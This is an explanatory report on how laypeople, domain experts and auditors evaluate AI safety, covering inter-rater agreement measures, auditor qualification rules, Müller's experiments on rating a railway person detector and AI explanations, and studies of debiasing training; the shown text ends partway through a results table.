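# Laypeople and experts as evaluators of AI safety: what training and professional background change

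## Who evaluates AI systems and how their agreement is measured

In human evaluation of AI safety, people judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or something it has produced, is safe enough for its intended use. Developers pay people to mark chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, some governments require outside firms to inspect how a company manages its AI, and survey researchers ask the public whether AI belongs in hospitals. Automated tests now do part of this work, but people still have to decide what counts as a failure and how many failures are tolerable. These people differ in training and profession. If professional background makes their verdicts more accurate, an organisation should choose its evaluators by background. Otherwise, it might do better to spend the money on clearer instructions or more raters.

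### Evaluators and their tasks

Studies of how background affects AI safety evaluation compare laypeople, domain experts and AI specialists. A layperson has no professional training in AI or in the field where the system operates. A domain expert works in that field, such as a train driver evaluating a system that monitors the track, or a psychiatrist evaluating one that responds to people in distress. An AI specialist researches or builds AI systems. These labels depend on the system being evaluated, so a train driver is a layperson when evaluating a medical chatbot. They can also overlap, since a psychiatrist may also train models. An auditor is anyone charged with judging whether a system meets a stated requirement, whatever their profession.

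Presumably, domain experts know which errors hurt people and AI specialists know where AI systems tend to fail. Laypeople have neither kind of knowledge, but they are cheap to hire and easy to find, and they are often the people the system will affect.

Evaluators' tasks vary in scope. The smallest is rating a single output, where the rater reads one reply and picks a label or a score. Auditing a component takes longer and needs documents as well as examples. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes a robot that the German railway company Deutsche Bahn is developing to drive underneath trains and photograph them, so that software can flag a torn cable or a crack. Experts from inside and outside the railway identify the hazards, the vendor must show that it has met the resulting safety requirements, and an independent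 assessor must check the software development process against EN 50716, a railway software standard. Assessing how developers worked is a very different job from deciding whether a photograph shows a torn cable. The largest task is judging a whole technology, as when a survey asks whether the benefits of AI in medical diagnosis outweigh its risks.

Whether a verdict can be checked against a right answer depends on the task. A cable is either torn or intact, so a verdict on its condition can be checked. A chatbot's reply to someone who hints at suicide can be checked against a written policy, although clinicians may dispute the policy. For a whole technology there is usually no right answer to check against, and two people who disagree may be giving different weight to the same risk. Calling one of them biased would require a standard that both accept.

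### Bias, noise and criterion shift

Evaluators can depart from their criterion, the standard they have been told to judge by, through bias or noise. Bias is a systematic departure in a predictable direction. A wine judge told to score only taste shows bias if they give the same wine more points after seeing a high price on the label. Noise is unsystematic variation between judgements that should be the same. A teacher might give an essay 62 on Monday and, having forgotten it, 68 on Friday, but mark the next essay lower on Friday than on Monday.

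Criterion shift means judging by a different standard from the assigned one. A hygiene inspector does this by marking a restaurant down for slow service. The inspector may judge the service accurately and consistently, but service is not what the inspection is meant to assess. Similarly, someone asked to judge whether a train's camera system detects people may instead judge whether the train would have hit anyone. They would then give a good mark to a system that missed a man standing safely on the next track. This possibility matters for interpreting a 2025 experiment in which laypeople rated such a detector.

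Distinguishing bias from noise is useful in practice because they have different remedies. For a numerical score, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the noise. Suppose that raters on a 100-point scale score 5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A single rater's expected squared error is 25 + 100 = 125. For the mean of 25 independent raters, it is 25 + 100/25 = 29. A thousand raters would bring it to 25.1, and no number of raters would bring it below 25. Averaging reduces noise but not shared bias, so if the raters' criterion has shifted in the same way, adding more raters makes the score more precise without correcting the shift.

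Training should reduce some noise, through practice on examples and through scales that describe each score in words. Evaluators can also hold a calibration session before rating starts, in which they practise on examples and discuss their differences. But averaging reduces noise too, and it requires no training. Criterion shift looks like the easiest problem for training to fix when its cause is a misread instruction, since a few examples with explanations could correct the misreading. The shift looks much harder to fix when the evaluator understands the instruction but thinks it is the wrong one. An inspector who previously waited tables for twenty years may find it difficult to leave the waiters out of the grade. In that case professional experience causes the shift, and more of it will not help. It is uncertain whether training can remove bias, because the wine judge can learn that prices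 influence scores and still feel that the expensive wine tastes better, and only experiments can show whether instruction removes such an effect.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which evaluators who rate the same items agree. The percentage of items on which they give the same answer can be a misleading measure when one answer is common. For example, two raters who each mark a random 5% of replies as unsafe, without reading them, will agree on about 90% of the replies (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905).

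Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the fraction of that amount the raters achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 chatbot outputs as follows.

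| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unsafe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A: safe | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two raters give the same verdict on 80 of the 100 outputs (10 unsafe and 70 safe), so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater marks 20% of the outputs as unsafe. If they did so independently, both would say "unsafe" on 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of the outputs and "safe" on 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which means that the improvement over chance is a little more than a third of the maximum possible. This counts as "fair" on a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and many papers still use, although its labels are a convention with no deeper justification.

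Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, which matters when comparing values from different studies. Suppose the same two raters had agreed on 40 unsafe and 40 safe outputs and again disagreed on the other 20, with each rater calling 10 of those unsafe. They would still agree on 80% of outputs, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. The same raw agreement can therefore produce a low kappa on a set of mostly harmless replies and a respectable one on a balanced set.

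Kappa is also a poor guide to why raters disagree. Suppose all 20 disagreements in the table fell in one cell, so that rater A flagged 20 outputs that rater B passed and the reverse never happened. Rater A would then call 30 outputs unsafe and rater B only 10. The disagreements would no longer look like noise, because rater A is plainly stricter, through either bias or a different criterion. Yet chance agreement would fall to 0.66 and kappa would rise to 0.41. The direction of the disagreements helps show whether raters are careless or applying different standards, and kappa leaves it out.

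Kappa in this form suits two raters and a few categories. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between the raters or noise. An ICC near 1 means that a score depends almost entirely on which reply is being rated, and an ICC near 0 means that it depends almost entirely on the rater or on chance. There are several versions of the ICC. Suppose one rater gives four replies the scores 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The "consistency" version is 1, because both raters put the replies in the same order with the same spacing. The "absolute agreement" version is about 0.77, because the second rater always scores one point lower. The choice of version matters if a score of 2 or less blocks a product's release.

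Papers may also report the ICC for the average of several raters, which is higher than the ICC for a single rater. A single-rater ICC of 0.30 corresponds to roughly 0.81 for the mean of ten raters, so readers need to check which one a paper reports. The ICC also falls when the items differ little from one another. If every reply in a test set is about equally good, the ICC can be low even when no two raters ever differ by more than a point.

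Krippendorff's alpha, developed by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, measures agreement among raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were randomly shuffled. It works with any number of raters, with categories or scores, and with missing data, which makes it popular when each rater sees only some of the items. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80.

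A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than they would if ratings were assigned at random. In an extreme case, where rater A calls the first two of four outputs unsafe and the last two safe, and rater B does the opposite, alpha is −0.75. With few items, a slightly negative value may be due to sampling error, but a clearly negative one suggests a systematic cause. A rater may have read the scale backwards, or the raters may hold opposed ideas of safe behaviour, so that one rewards a feature the other penalises. More practice with the scale would fix only the first problem. This distinction is relevant to psychiatrists' ratings of chatbot replies, where agreement was low even though the raters shared a profession.

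### Agreement and correctness

Agreement coefficients such as kappa measure how closely raters match one another, without checking whether they are right. Suppose that 20 of 100 chatbot replies are dangerous. Ten are crude, and the other ten politely recommend a harmful dose of medicine. Two raters who both react to tone will flag the ten crude replies and pass everything else. They agree on all 100 replies, so their kappa is 1, but each has missed half of the dangerous replies. Raters who share a training course, a profession or a culture may well miss the same dangers. A calibration session could add to the problem, because it brings raters' judgments closer together and they could settle on the wrong standard as easily as the right one.

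Low agreement is more informative than high agreement because it limits how accurate the raters can be. If each reply really is either safe or unsafe and two raters disagree on 20 of 100, one of them must be wrong on each of those 20. Together they have made at least 20 errors in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. High agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, since raters can agree on a wrong verdict. To find out whether evaluators are right, researchers need cases where they have established the answer by some other means, such as a person they know to be on the track. Such cases are easier to find for a detector than for a conversation.

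### What the rules require of auditors

Laws and standards on AI auditing deal with competence mostly through qualifications and independence. Under the EU AI Act, many providers of high-risk systems assess their own conformity. A notified body, meaning an outside testing organisation designated by a member state, is required chiefly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as medical devices. Article 31 requires the body to be independent of the provider and to have staff with knowledge and experience of the relevant types of AI and data. In rail, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) defines an "assessment body" as an independent and competent person or organisation, possibly from within the company, that provides "a judgement, based on evidence" of whether a system can fulfil its safety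 requirements. Its Annex II requires competence in risk management, in the affected parts of the railway, and in safety or quality management. In the United States, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it goes further than the California and New York laws on frontier AI by requiring a yearly outside audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this duty applies from January 2028 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft describes the auditor as "qualified", independent and without a financial interest in the developer, and mentions no test of the auditor's judgement. From 2029, California's AB 1405 (enacted text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026)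 bars anyone outside a state registry from selling or conducting audits of compliance with state AI law. It sets detailed rules on conflicts of interest and requires that the members of an audit team "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills. Applicants must also explain the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their protocols, but this provision does not require them to measure these qualities.

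The most specific requirements are in ISO/IEC 42006, a standard that ISO (2025) published for organisations that certify other organisations' AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces its clauses. An auditor needs education equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of training in auditing, and either ten days of audit practice or three audits within the last five years. The underlying general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, comes closest of these rules to testing judgement. It requires a competent evaluator to watch a new auditor conduct an audit, and the certifier to evaluate each auditor on site periodically afterwards. Observation can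 expose sloppy work, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy because the observer and the auditor may share the same blind spot. These provisions do not require certifiers to compare the verdicts of two auditors who examined the same system separately, or to test how many defects auditors find in a system whose defects are already known. California may yet add a requirement of this kind through SB 813, a law on standards for AI audits that the governor signed together with its companion, AB 1405, according to CIO Dive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed the June 2026 draft, under which a new commission would write the criteria for recognising auditors with "demonstrated expertise".

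Readers of an audit often cannot tell who did the judging. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every AI evaluation come with a structured statement of who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the result. The statement would include the auditors' expertise, such as accreditations, and their background, such as earlier evaluations, in anonymous form if privacy requires it. When Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, they found details of the evaluators' expertise in 12 and of their background in 3. By their scoring, 11 of 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies had a provision on reporting who the auditors were. An audit card would let a reader notice, for example, that everyone on the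 team was an AI specialist and nobody had worked in the field where the system operates, though it would not show how accurately the auditors judge. Three of the ten people whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that the quality of evaluators is currently judged mainly through informal impressions of their past work and reputation.

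## Laypeople rating a person detector for trains

A driverless train needs software to take over the driver's visual tasks, including detecting people in camera images. Before a railway relies on such a detector, someone has to judge whether it is good enough. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments on how laypeople make this judgement. Romy Müller, an engineering psychologist at TUD Dresden University of Technology, ran them as part of XRAISE, a project on explainable AI in railway safety evaluation that the German Federal Railway Authority is funding from 2024 to 2026, according to TU Dresden (2023).

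### The task and the instruction

Müller recruited 33 new participants for each experiment from the university's participant pool. Their ages ranged from 18 to 74, with a mean of about 28. They watched 48 sequences of ten still images, which she had picked from railway videos. Most sequences showed people in a shunting yard crossing the tracks, lying on them or standing in groups. The rest showed passengers at ordinary stations.

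Müller placed translucent red ellipses over people by hand and presented them as a detector's output, so she could decide exactly whom the "AI" missed and in which images. The scenes came in sets of three similar ones, for example three different people lying on the track. She rotated the type of detection within each set, so that a scene with perfect highlights for one participant had a mistake for another. Differences between perfect and faulty detection therefore do not come from the scenes. She could not rotate people's positions this way, because the scene determined whether a missed person was on the track.

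For each sequence, participants rated each of the ten images by answering "How well has the AI done its job?" on a slider from 0 (very poorly) to 100 (very well). They then watched the sequence again, gave it an overall rating and explained that rating in writing. Müller's main results use the overall rating.

Before starting, everyone watched a two-and-a-half-minute video. It explained that current AI systems, including this one, could not evaluate risks such as whether somebody might step onto the tracks. The system's only task was to detect everyone in the image without mistaking objects for people. On a plain reading, this assigned criterion gives a person on a platform the same weight as a person on the rails.

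### Ratings of misses

Experiment 1 compared perfect detection with two kinds of miss. In some sequences the detector missed people who were hard to see because they were small, low in contrast, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. In others it missed people in plain sight. The mean rating was 95.0 for perfect detection, 66.2 when the detector missed hard-to-see people and 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight. Most of the drop (28.8 points) came from missing anyone at all, and missing people in plain sight lowered the mean rating by a further 12.3 points.

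The missed person's position made a larger difference. Müller recorded how far away the person was and whether they were in the train's path, the area where a passing train would hit them. The table gives the mean ratings for hard-to-see misses, which appeared in all three experiments.

| Position of the missed person | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, under 40 m away | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.8 |
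| In the train's path, 40–80 m away | 56.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| In the train's path, over 80 m away | 62.3 | 56.6 | 67.7 |
| Outside the path, under 40 m away | 68.6 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| Outside the path, 40–80 m away | 76.5 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Outside the path, over 80 m away | 81.9 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

In Experiment 1, ratings for the most and least dangerous positions differed by 45.6 points, nearly half the scale. This was the largest effect of any factor Müller examined. When the detector missed a person in plain sight, participants gave ratings of about 45 if the person was in the train's path and about 65 if not. Distance made no significant difference to these ratings.

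By contrast, participants paid surprisingly little attention to how long a miss lasted. In Experiment 1, the average rating across both kinds of miss was 68.9 when the detector missed someone in two of the ten images. It fell to 55.5 for three images and then stayed level, at 56.1 for four to nine images and 57.8 for all ten. Yet a detector that never finds a person is worse than one that loses them for three images, whether the aim is to detect people or to avoid hitting them. The number of affected images varied by scene, so the level ratings may partly reflect other differences between the scenes.

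Ratings also depended on how many people were in the scene. When the detector missed somebody who was hard to see, the rating was 57.4 if that person was alone and 75.9 if they were in a group of five to seven, which makes sense if participants judged the detector by the share of people it found. In groups of eight or more, the rating fell to 58.7. Müller attributes this drop to the stimuli, because the scenes with large groups tended to show people in danger, such as crossing the tracks.

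Participants' written explanations, which Müller sorted into 44 categories, give some idea of what they had in mind. In Experiment 1, 63% of the explanations mentioned a miss. The scene features mentioned most often were the distance to the train (about 15%) and someone being on the tracks (14%). Only 7% of explanations mentioned danger itself, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across participants, so a few people probably wrote about danger often and many hardly ever did. Remarks about position are ambiguous, because someone who writes that the AI missed the man on the tracks may be explaining why the miss was serious or just identifying which man they mean.

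### Leniency towards mistakes a human might make

Müller calls misses of hard-to-see people "plausible" and expected participants to forgive them more readily than misses of people in plain sight. This may be because people assume an AI sees as they do, a tendency that the psychologist Shane Mueller named cognitive anthropomorphism in 2020. Someone who can barely make out a figure in the distance may not expect the software to find it. But this assumption doesn't reliably predict what a detector will miss, because image-recognition systems also fail on images that look easy to people. Müller cites a 2006 finding by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson that people lose trust in a detector and underestimate its reliability when it fails on easy-looking images.

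Participants were lenient about hard-to-see misses but still penalized them. They rated these misses 56.4 when the person was relatively easy to detect and about 70 when detection was harder. Even when they could barely see the person themselves, they gave a rating about 25 points lower than for perfect detection.

Müller offers two other explanations for the 12-point difference between the two kinds of miss. The first is that small figures are also farther away, so the train may still have time to brake, which would make the leniency sensible. This explanation fits a shunting yard better than the open line, where a train can need several hundred metres to stop. The second is timing. People usually looked small early in a sequence and larger later, so in a typical hard-to-see miss the detector found the person late, while in a typical plain-sight miss it lost someone it had already found.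 Many participants complained about such losses when explaining their ratings, so they may have been marking down erratic behaviour, and the experiment cannot separate this from the assumption that an AI sees as humans do.

If participants were making that assumption, it would be a more worrying departure from the instruction than the effect of danger. The instruction required the detector to find everyone, and a train is just as likely to hit a person half hidden by a bush as one in plain view. Leniency towards human-like mistakes would then be wrong whether the goal was to detect people or to avoid collisions.

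### False alarms and combined mistakes

In Experiment 2, Müller replaced the misses in plain sight with false alarms, in which the detector found everybody but also highlighted an object such as a safety vest, a poster of a person or railway equipment. Participants rated perfect detection 95.1, false alarms 78.8 and hard-to-see misses 65.3. Earlier research had often found that false alarms damage performance and trust more than misses do, but those studies mostly used difficult detection tasks, whereas these participants could easily spot the mistakes. The consequences also differ on a railway, where a false alarm may cause a needless stop and a miss may kill someone.

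The positions of the mistakes explain much of the gap. Only two of the 48 sequences had a falsely highlighted object in the train's path, while many of the missed people were in it. When Müller compared only mistakes outside the path, misses scored lower than false alarms at under 40 metres (68.5 against 77.8), but the scores did not differ significantly at medium range (77.8 against 78.6) or further away (80.1 against 81.8). Participants therefore showed no general preference for either type of mistake, and were mainly harsher on misses that could lead to a collision.

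Experiment 3 put a miss and a false alarm in the same sequence. Participants rated a miss alone at 71.5 and a miss with a false alarm at 65.1, so the false alarm lowered the rating by 6.4 points. In Experiment 2, a false alarm alone had lowered the rating by 16.3 points compared with perfect detection. (Müller gives 21.2, the distance from 100, the top of the scale.) The combined rating would have been about 55 if the two deductions had simply added up, and still only about 59 if a false alarm removed a fixed proportion of the score. A participant who has already taken off many points for a miss seems to take off few more for a second mistake. An audit that collects a single overall score could therefore understate how many different things are wrong with a system.

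Müller also concludes that ratings of misses did not depend on which other mistakes appeared in the experiment, but her figures make this less certain. The same misses were rated 65.3 in Experiment 2, where the other mistake was a false alarm alone, and 71.5 in Experiment 3, where it was a miss combined with a false alarm. Based on the standard deviations she reports, this difference is about 2.3 standard errors, although she reports no test across experiments and the participants were different people. A miss may seem less serious when participants also see a worse mistake. The journal version of *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* (2025) adds a calculation showing that 16 to 34 participants are enough to detect an effect with a partial eta squared (roughly, the share of variation a factor explains) of 0.2. Müller calls such an effect small,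 but by the usual convention anything above 0.14 is large. With 33 participants, she was very likely to detect the effect of position, which was 0.585 in Experiment 1, but could easily have overlooked modest effects.

### One rating for the sequence or ten for its images

When the detector made mistakes, participants rated a whole sequence lower than the average of their own ratings for its ten images. In Experiment 1, the image ratings averaged 74.5 for sequences with hard-to-see misses, while the overall rating was 66.2. For sequences with misses in plain sight, the image average was 69.0 and the overall rating was 53.9. The gaps in the other two experiments were 5 to 11 points. Overall ratings were not lower than the image average when detection was perfect.

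A few bad images thus weigh more in a person's overall impression than in an average. Neither number is clearly the correct one. A train that analyses many images a second can make up for a brief lapse, which favours the average. But an average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose the detector finds a person in eight images, which earn 95 each, and loses them in the last two, which earn 20 each. The average is 80, even if the train reaches the person in those last two images. Müller points out that rating whole sequences takes much less work and, on her evidence, does not make evaluators more lenient. Her participants always rated the individual images first, though, so they had already marked each mistake before giving the overall rating. Someone who sees only the whole sequence might judge it differently.

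### Two detectors with the same number of misses

The effect of position matters most when an auditor must choose between systems. Suppose two detectors process the same ten images, each showing two people. One person is on the track 30 metres ahead of the train, and the other is standing 90 metres away, well clear of the track. Detector A misses the person on the track in four images and always finds the other one. Detector B always finds the person on the track and misses the distant one in four images. Neither produces a false alarm.

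| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| People found, all positions | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| People found in the train's path | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Rank under person detection | Tied | Tied |
| Rank under collision avoidance | Second | First |

Under the criterion Müller gave her participants, the detectors should get the same score. Her participants would presumably have scored B much higher, because in Experiment 1, misses in these two positions received average scores of 36.3 and 81.9 when the missed people were hard to see.

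The two criteria can also produce opposite rankings. A hypothetical detector C that misses the distant person in all ten images would find only 10 of 20 people. It would be clearly worse than A at detecting people but better at avoiding collisions in these scenes, because it would find everyone in the train's path. Participants would probably have preferred C to A as well, since a person's position strongly affected their ratings, while increasing the number of affected images beyond two hardly changed them.

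Whether C is the safer choice depends on why it missed the distant person. The detector in the experiment had no information about danger, so it was partly luck that the person it missed was standing clear of the track. If C overlooks anyone wearing grey, the next person in grey may be on the rails, and a rating of 82 would have hidden the fault. The fault may be harmless if C overlooks people only when they are far away and the train moves slowly enough to stop once they are close. An engineer repairing the detector needs to know about the missed person in either case, while a railway estimating how many collisions to expect needs a score that takes danger into account.

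### Whether the effect of danger is a bias

Müller suggests that her participants judged the detector by collision avoidance when they were supposed to judge it by person detection. This would be criterion shift, but there are good reasons to doubt that the whole effect was their mistake.

The instruction was less clear than it looks. The video introduced the experiment as a study of how people evaluate the safety of AI systems. It explained that the detector could not judge danger, but it didn't tell participants to ignore danger when grading the detector, or how many points to deduct for a miss. Someone who understood every word could still reasonably think that a detector on a train exists to prevent collisions, and that some misses are therefore worse than others.

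Safety engineers can take the same view. In a February 2025 presentation, safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless regional trains, set the target that the system should be "overall as good as driver". It translated this into a failure rate of 1%, meaning the share of cases the detector misses, with hits and misses counted against the definition of the safety functions. If that definition covers only people whom the train could hit, overlooking a man on a distant platform does not count as a miss. The project therefore settles the role of danger in writing before anyone starts counting, whereas Müller's participants each settled it privately. In some systems, the AI itself has to judge danger. *CogRail* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that interpret railway images, instructs a model to act as a railway traffic safety officer, to say whether an object is on the track, on the ballast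 or outside the railway zone, and to rate the threat from its movement. An evaluator who penalised such a model more heavily for overlooking someone on the track would be applying the right criterion.

A few responses are harder to defend because the participants had replaced the criterion they were given. Some marked the detector down for highlighting people who were obviously not in danger, although highlighting these people was its task. Others wanted it to highlight a pram on the tracks, or a car because somebody might be sitting in it, but the instruction counts such a highlight as a false alarm unless a person is visible. Giving some misses more weight than others cannot justify taking points off for a correct detection. The average ratings do not show how many other participants also replaced the criterion.

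The size of the effect is also uncertain, because people far from the train were not only safer but also looked smaller and were harder to see. Some participants praised the detector for highlighting people they could not yet see themselves, so they may well have overlooked some of the distant people it missed. A participant who does not notice a miss will give a rating near 95, and a few such ratings would raise the average for distant positions.

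Comparing people at similar distances removes part of this problem. In all three experiments, participants rated the detector 17 to 32 points lower for missing hard-to-see people in the train's path than for missing hard-to-see people in the same distance band outside it. For misses in plain sight, the difference was about 20 points. This suggests that being in the train's path lowered ratings by roughly 20 points independently of visibility, and that the full gap of 45.6 overstates the effect of danger alone. The 20-point estimate still depends on a small set of scenes, which also differed in people's posture and in how many people were present. Each participant saw only 16 sequences with hard-to-see misses, spread over six positions. Müller reused the scenes in all three experiments, so the close agreement between the results is good evidence that other laypeople would respond similarly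 to these images, but much weaker evidence about other images.

Every participant received the instruction, and no comparison group rated the same sequences without it. It is therefore unclear whether the instruction reduced the effect of position, say from 80 points to 45, or made no difference. The results do show that a short explanation was not enough to make position irrelevant. Müller remarks that training often fails to remove biases and predicts that AI specialists and railway experts would rate the detector differently, but she tested neither idea.

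The journal version ends with a more generous interpretation. Human vision does not process the presence of a person and the danger to that person as separate tasks, so people cannot easily judge one without the other. Müller proposes that developers might aim for this quality in future AI systems rather than see it only as a defect of human evaluators. That seems a sensible goal for designing a complete system. It is less useful to an auditor who has to approve a single component, because a low rating could come from either poor detection or a dangerous scene.

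### Ratings of an AI's explanations

Müller later studied systems tasked with judging danger. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 laypeople rated a simulated AI that classified 60 images of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. Each decision came with an explanation called a "concept", a set of five snippets from other images that supposedly caused a similar response inside the AI. With this kind of explainable AI (XAI), viewers have to work out for themselves what the snippets have in common, and therefore which features the AI used.

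Some concepts matched the classified image closely. For example, if the image showed somebody walking on the tracks, so did all five snippets. Other concepts kept the person's relation to the tracks but varied the action, such as walking or standing. Müller expected participants to like these general concepts as much as the precise ones, because they suggest that the AI has learned what makes the situation dangerous. But participants rated the precise concepts 62.8 and the general ones 54.8. Concepts that consistently showed the wrong action scored about the same as the general ones, at 56.6. The rating fell to 39.9 when the snippets varied people's relation to the tracks, and to 31.9 when they matched only in something like the colour of a coat.

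Participants' agreement with the AI's decision affected their ratings even more than the explanation did. Before seeing the concept, they had said whether they thought the decision was correct. A precise concept was rated 90.8 for "dangerous" decisions and 86.5 for "not dangerous" ones when participants agreed with the decision, but 40.7 and 33.1 when they disagreed. Even an irrelevant concept was rated higher when they agreed (44.3 and 50.5) than a precise one was when they disagreed.

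This is not clearly a bias either. Participants were again asked how well the AI had done its job, and the instructions said that they could consider whether its decision was correct and choose how much weight to give that. A wrong decision about danger is a good reason for a low rating. But participants judged correctness by their own opinion, and Müller analysed agreement because she expected people to differ about what is dangerous. If a layperson misjudges a scene, an AI that judged it correctly will lose about 50 points. Unlike with the person detector, there was no agreed answer against which to check the rater's judgment.

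Müller thought that participants might value general concepts more if they knew more about AI, for example that a system which learns its training images too precisely often fails on new ones. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, gave 59 participants this kind of background in a new experiment. Participants watched a video of five and a half minutes, which used the example of recognising a dog. They learned that the images in an explanation could be too similar to the classified image, which raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images.

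The participants then rated 128 explanations of decisions about trespassers near railway tracks. Each explanation consisted of five images, and either all five or only two or three of them shared a given feature with the classified image. One of the four features, the background, was irrelevant to danger because all the pictures came from one railway test site. If all five images share the classified image's background, the AI has probably used the background in its decision, and participants should give a lower rating.

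| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants preferred the three relevant features to stay the same, and this preference was stronger for more relevant features. Their ratings for repeated and varied backgrounds did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Of the 59 participants, 40 were indifferent to background, with average ratings for the two that differed by less than 5 points. Another 14 preferred the repeated background, and only 5 preferred the varied one, although the video should have led participants to prefer it.

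The average also combines cases with different results. Repeating the background made no difference to the ratings when the images matched in all the relevant features. When distance and direction varied and the action stayed the same, participants rated explanations with repeated backgrounds higher. These explanations should cause the most concern, because they suggest that the AI recognises danger from the scenery instead of the person's position, and such an AI will fail in other places.

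Müller and Klausing suspect that participants replaced a hard question with an easier one, which psychologists call attribute substitution. Participants may have asked whether the background matters for danger, rather than what its repetition reveals about the AI's inner workings, and ignored it because it doesn't affect danger. Müller and Klausing see a parallel with the person detector, whose raters also seemed to rely on their own knowledge of what matters in a scene. A more charitable explanation they consider is that people often keep unimportant details constant when explaining something, so that the important difference stands out, and participants may have understood the repeated background this way.

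This experiment is a stricter test of instruction than the one with the person detector, because the warning described the same flaw that participants then had to notice. It has the same design gap, though, because everyone received the warning and nobody knows how people would have rated the explanations without it. The warning was also fairly abstract, so participants had to apply a lesson about dogs to railway scenes and work out for themselves that the background was what to watch. Müller and Klausing acknowledge that a more explicit instruction might work better, but they doubt that it would solve the problem outside the laboratory. An exactly repeated background is easy to see, but a real system might produce explanations drawn only from rural areas or only from sunny days. An evaluator who had learned to object to repeated backgrounds could look through many of these explanations without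 noticing what they shared.

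## Experiments on training people out of judgement biases

Müller expected the objection that professional auditors, unlike her participants, would be trained to evaluate AI and so would not show the same biases. She replied that, according to decades of psychological research, instruction and training "often do not make humans immune to biases", but she cited no study. The existing studies are somewhat more encouraging than she suggests, although nearly all of them measured bias with short test questions and none involved a safety audit.

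When training reduces or removes a bias, researchers speak of retention if the effect is still there weeks later. They speak of transfer if the effect appears in a task that differs from the practice material, ideally one that nobody has announced as a test. An auditor would need both, because months may pass between the course and the audit, and the system will not look like the exercises.

Early experiments were discouraging. In his 1982 chapter "Debiasing", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed four methods: warn people about the bias, tell them which way it pushes their judgement, give them feedback on their own answers, or give them extended feedback with coaching. According to *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), early training improved reasoning in the area it covered, but the improvement often failed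 to carry over to new problems unless the training was as long as a statistics course or the trainees knew they were being tested.

### One session with a game or a video

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single session could do better. A research agency of the US intelligence services funded the work and chose six biases that it thought affected intelligence analysis. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better) and the bias blind spot (seeing oneself as less biased than one's peers). The second covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information one receives), over-reliance on representativeness (judging how likely something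 is by how typical it looks) and projection (assuming other people think and feel as one does).

The participants were members of the public in Pittsburgh, most of whom had some college education. In each experiment, about 240 people completed the laboratory session. Roughly two thirds, chosen at random, played a detective game for about an hour, and the rest watched a 30-minute video. The video explained each bias with acted examples and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and were led into biased decisions along the way. They then learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on further problems.

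Everyone took a test of bias before the session, immediately after it, and again online eight weeks later (twelve in the second experiment), with new questions each time. Scores ran from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all biased answers). In the first experiment, the game reduced the overall score by 46% immediately and 35% at the follow-up, while the video reduced it by 19% and 20%. In the second, the game reduced it by 32% and 24%, and the video by 26% and 19%. The table shows the reduction in each bias as d, a standardised effect size for which 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

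| Bias | Game, straight after | Game, at follow-up | Video, straight after | Video, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
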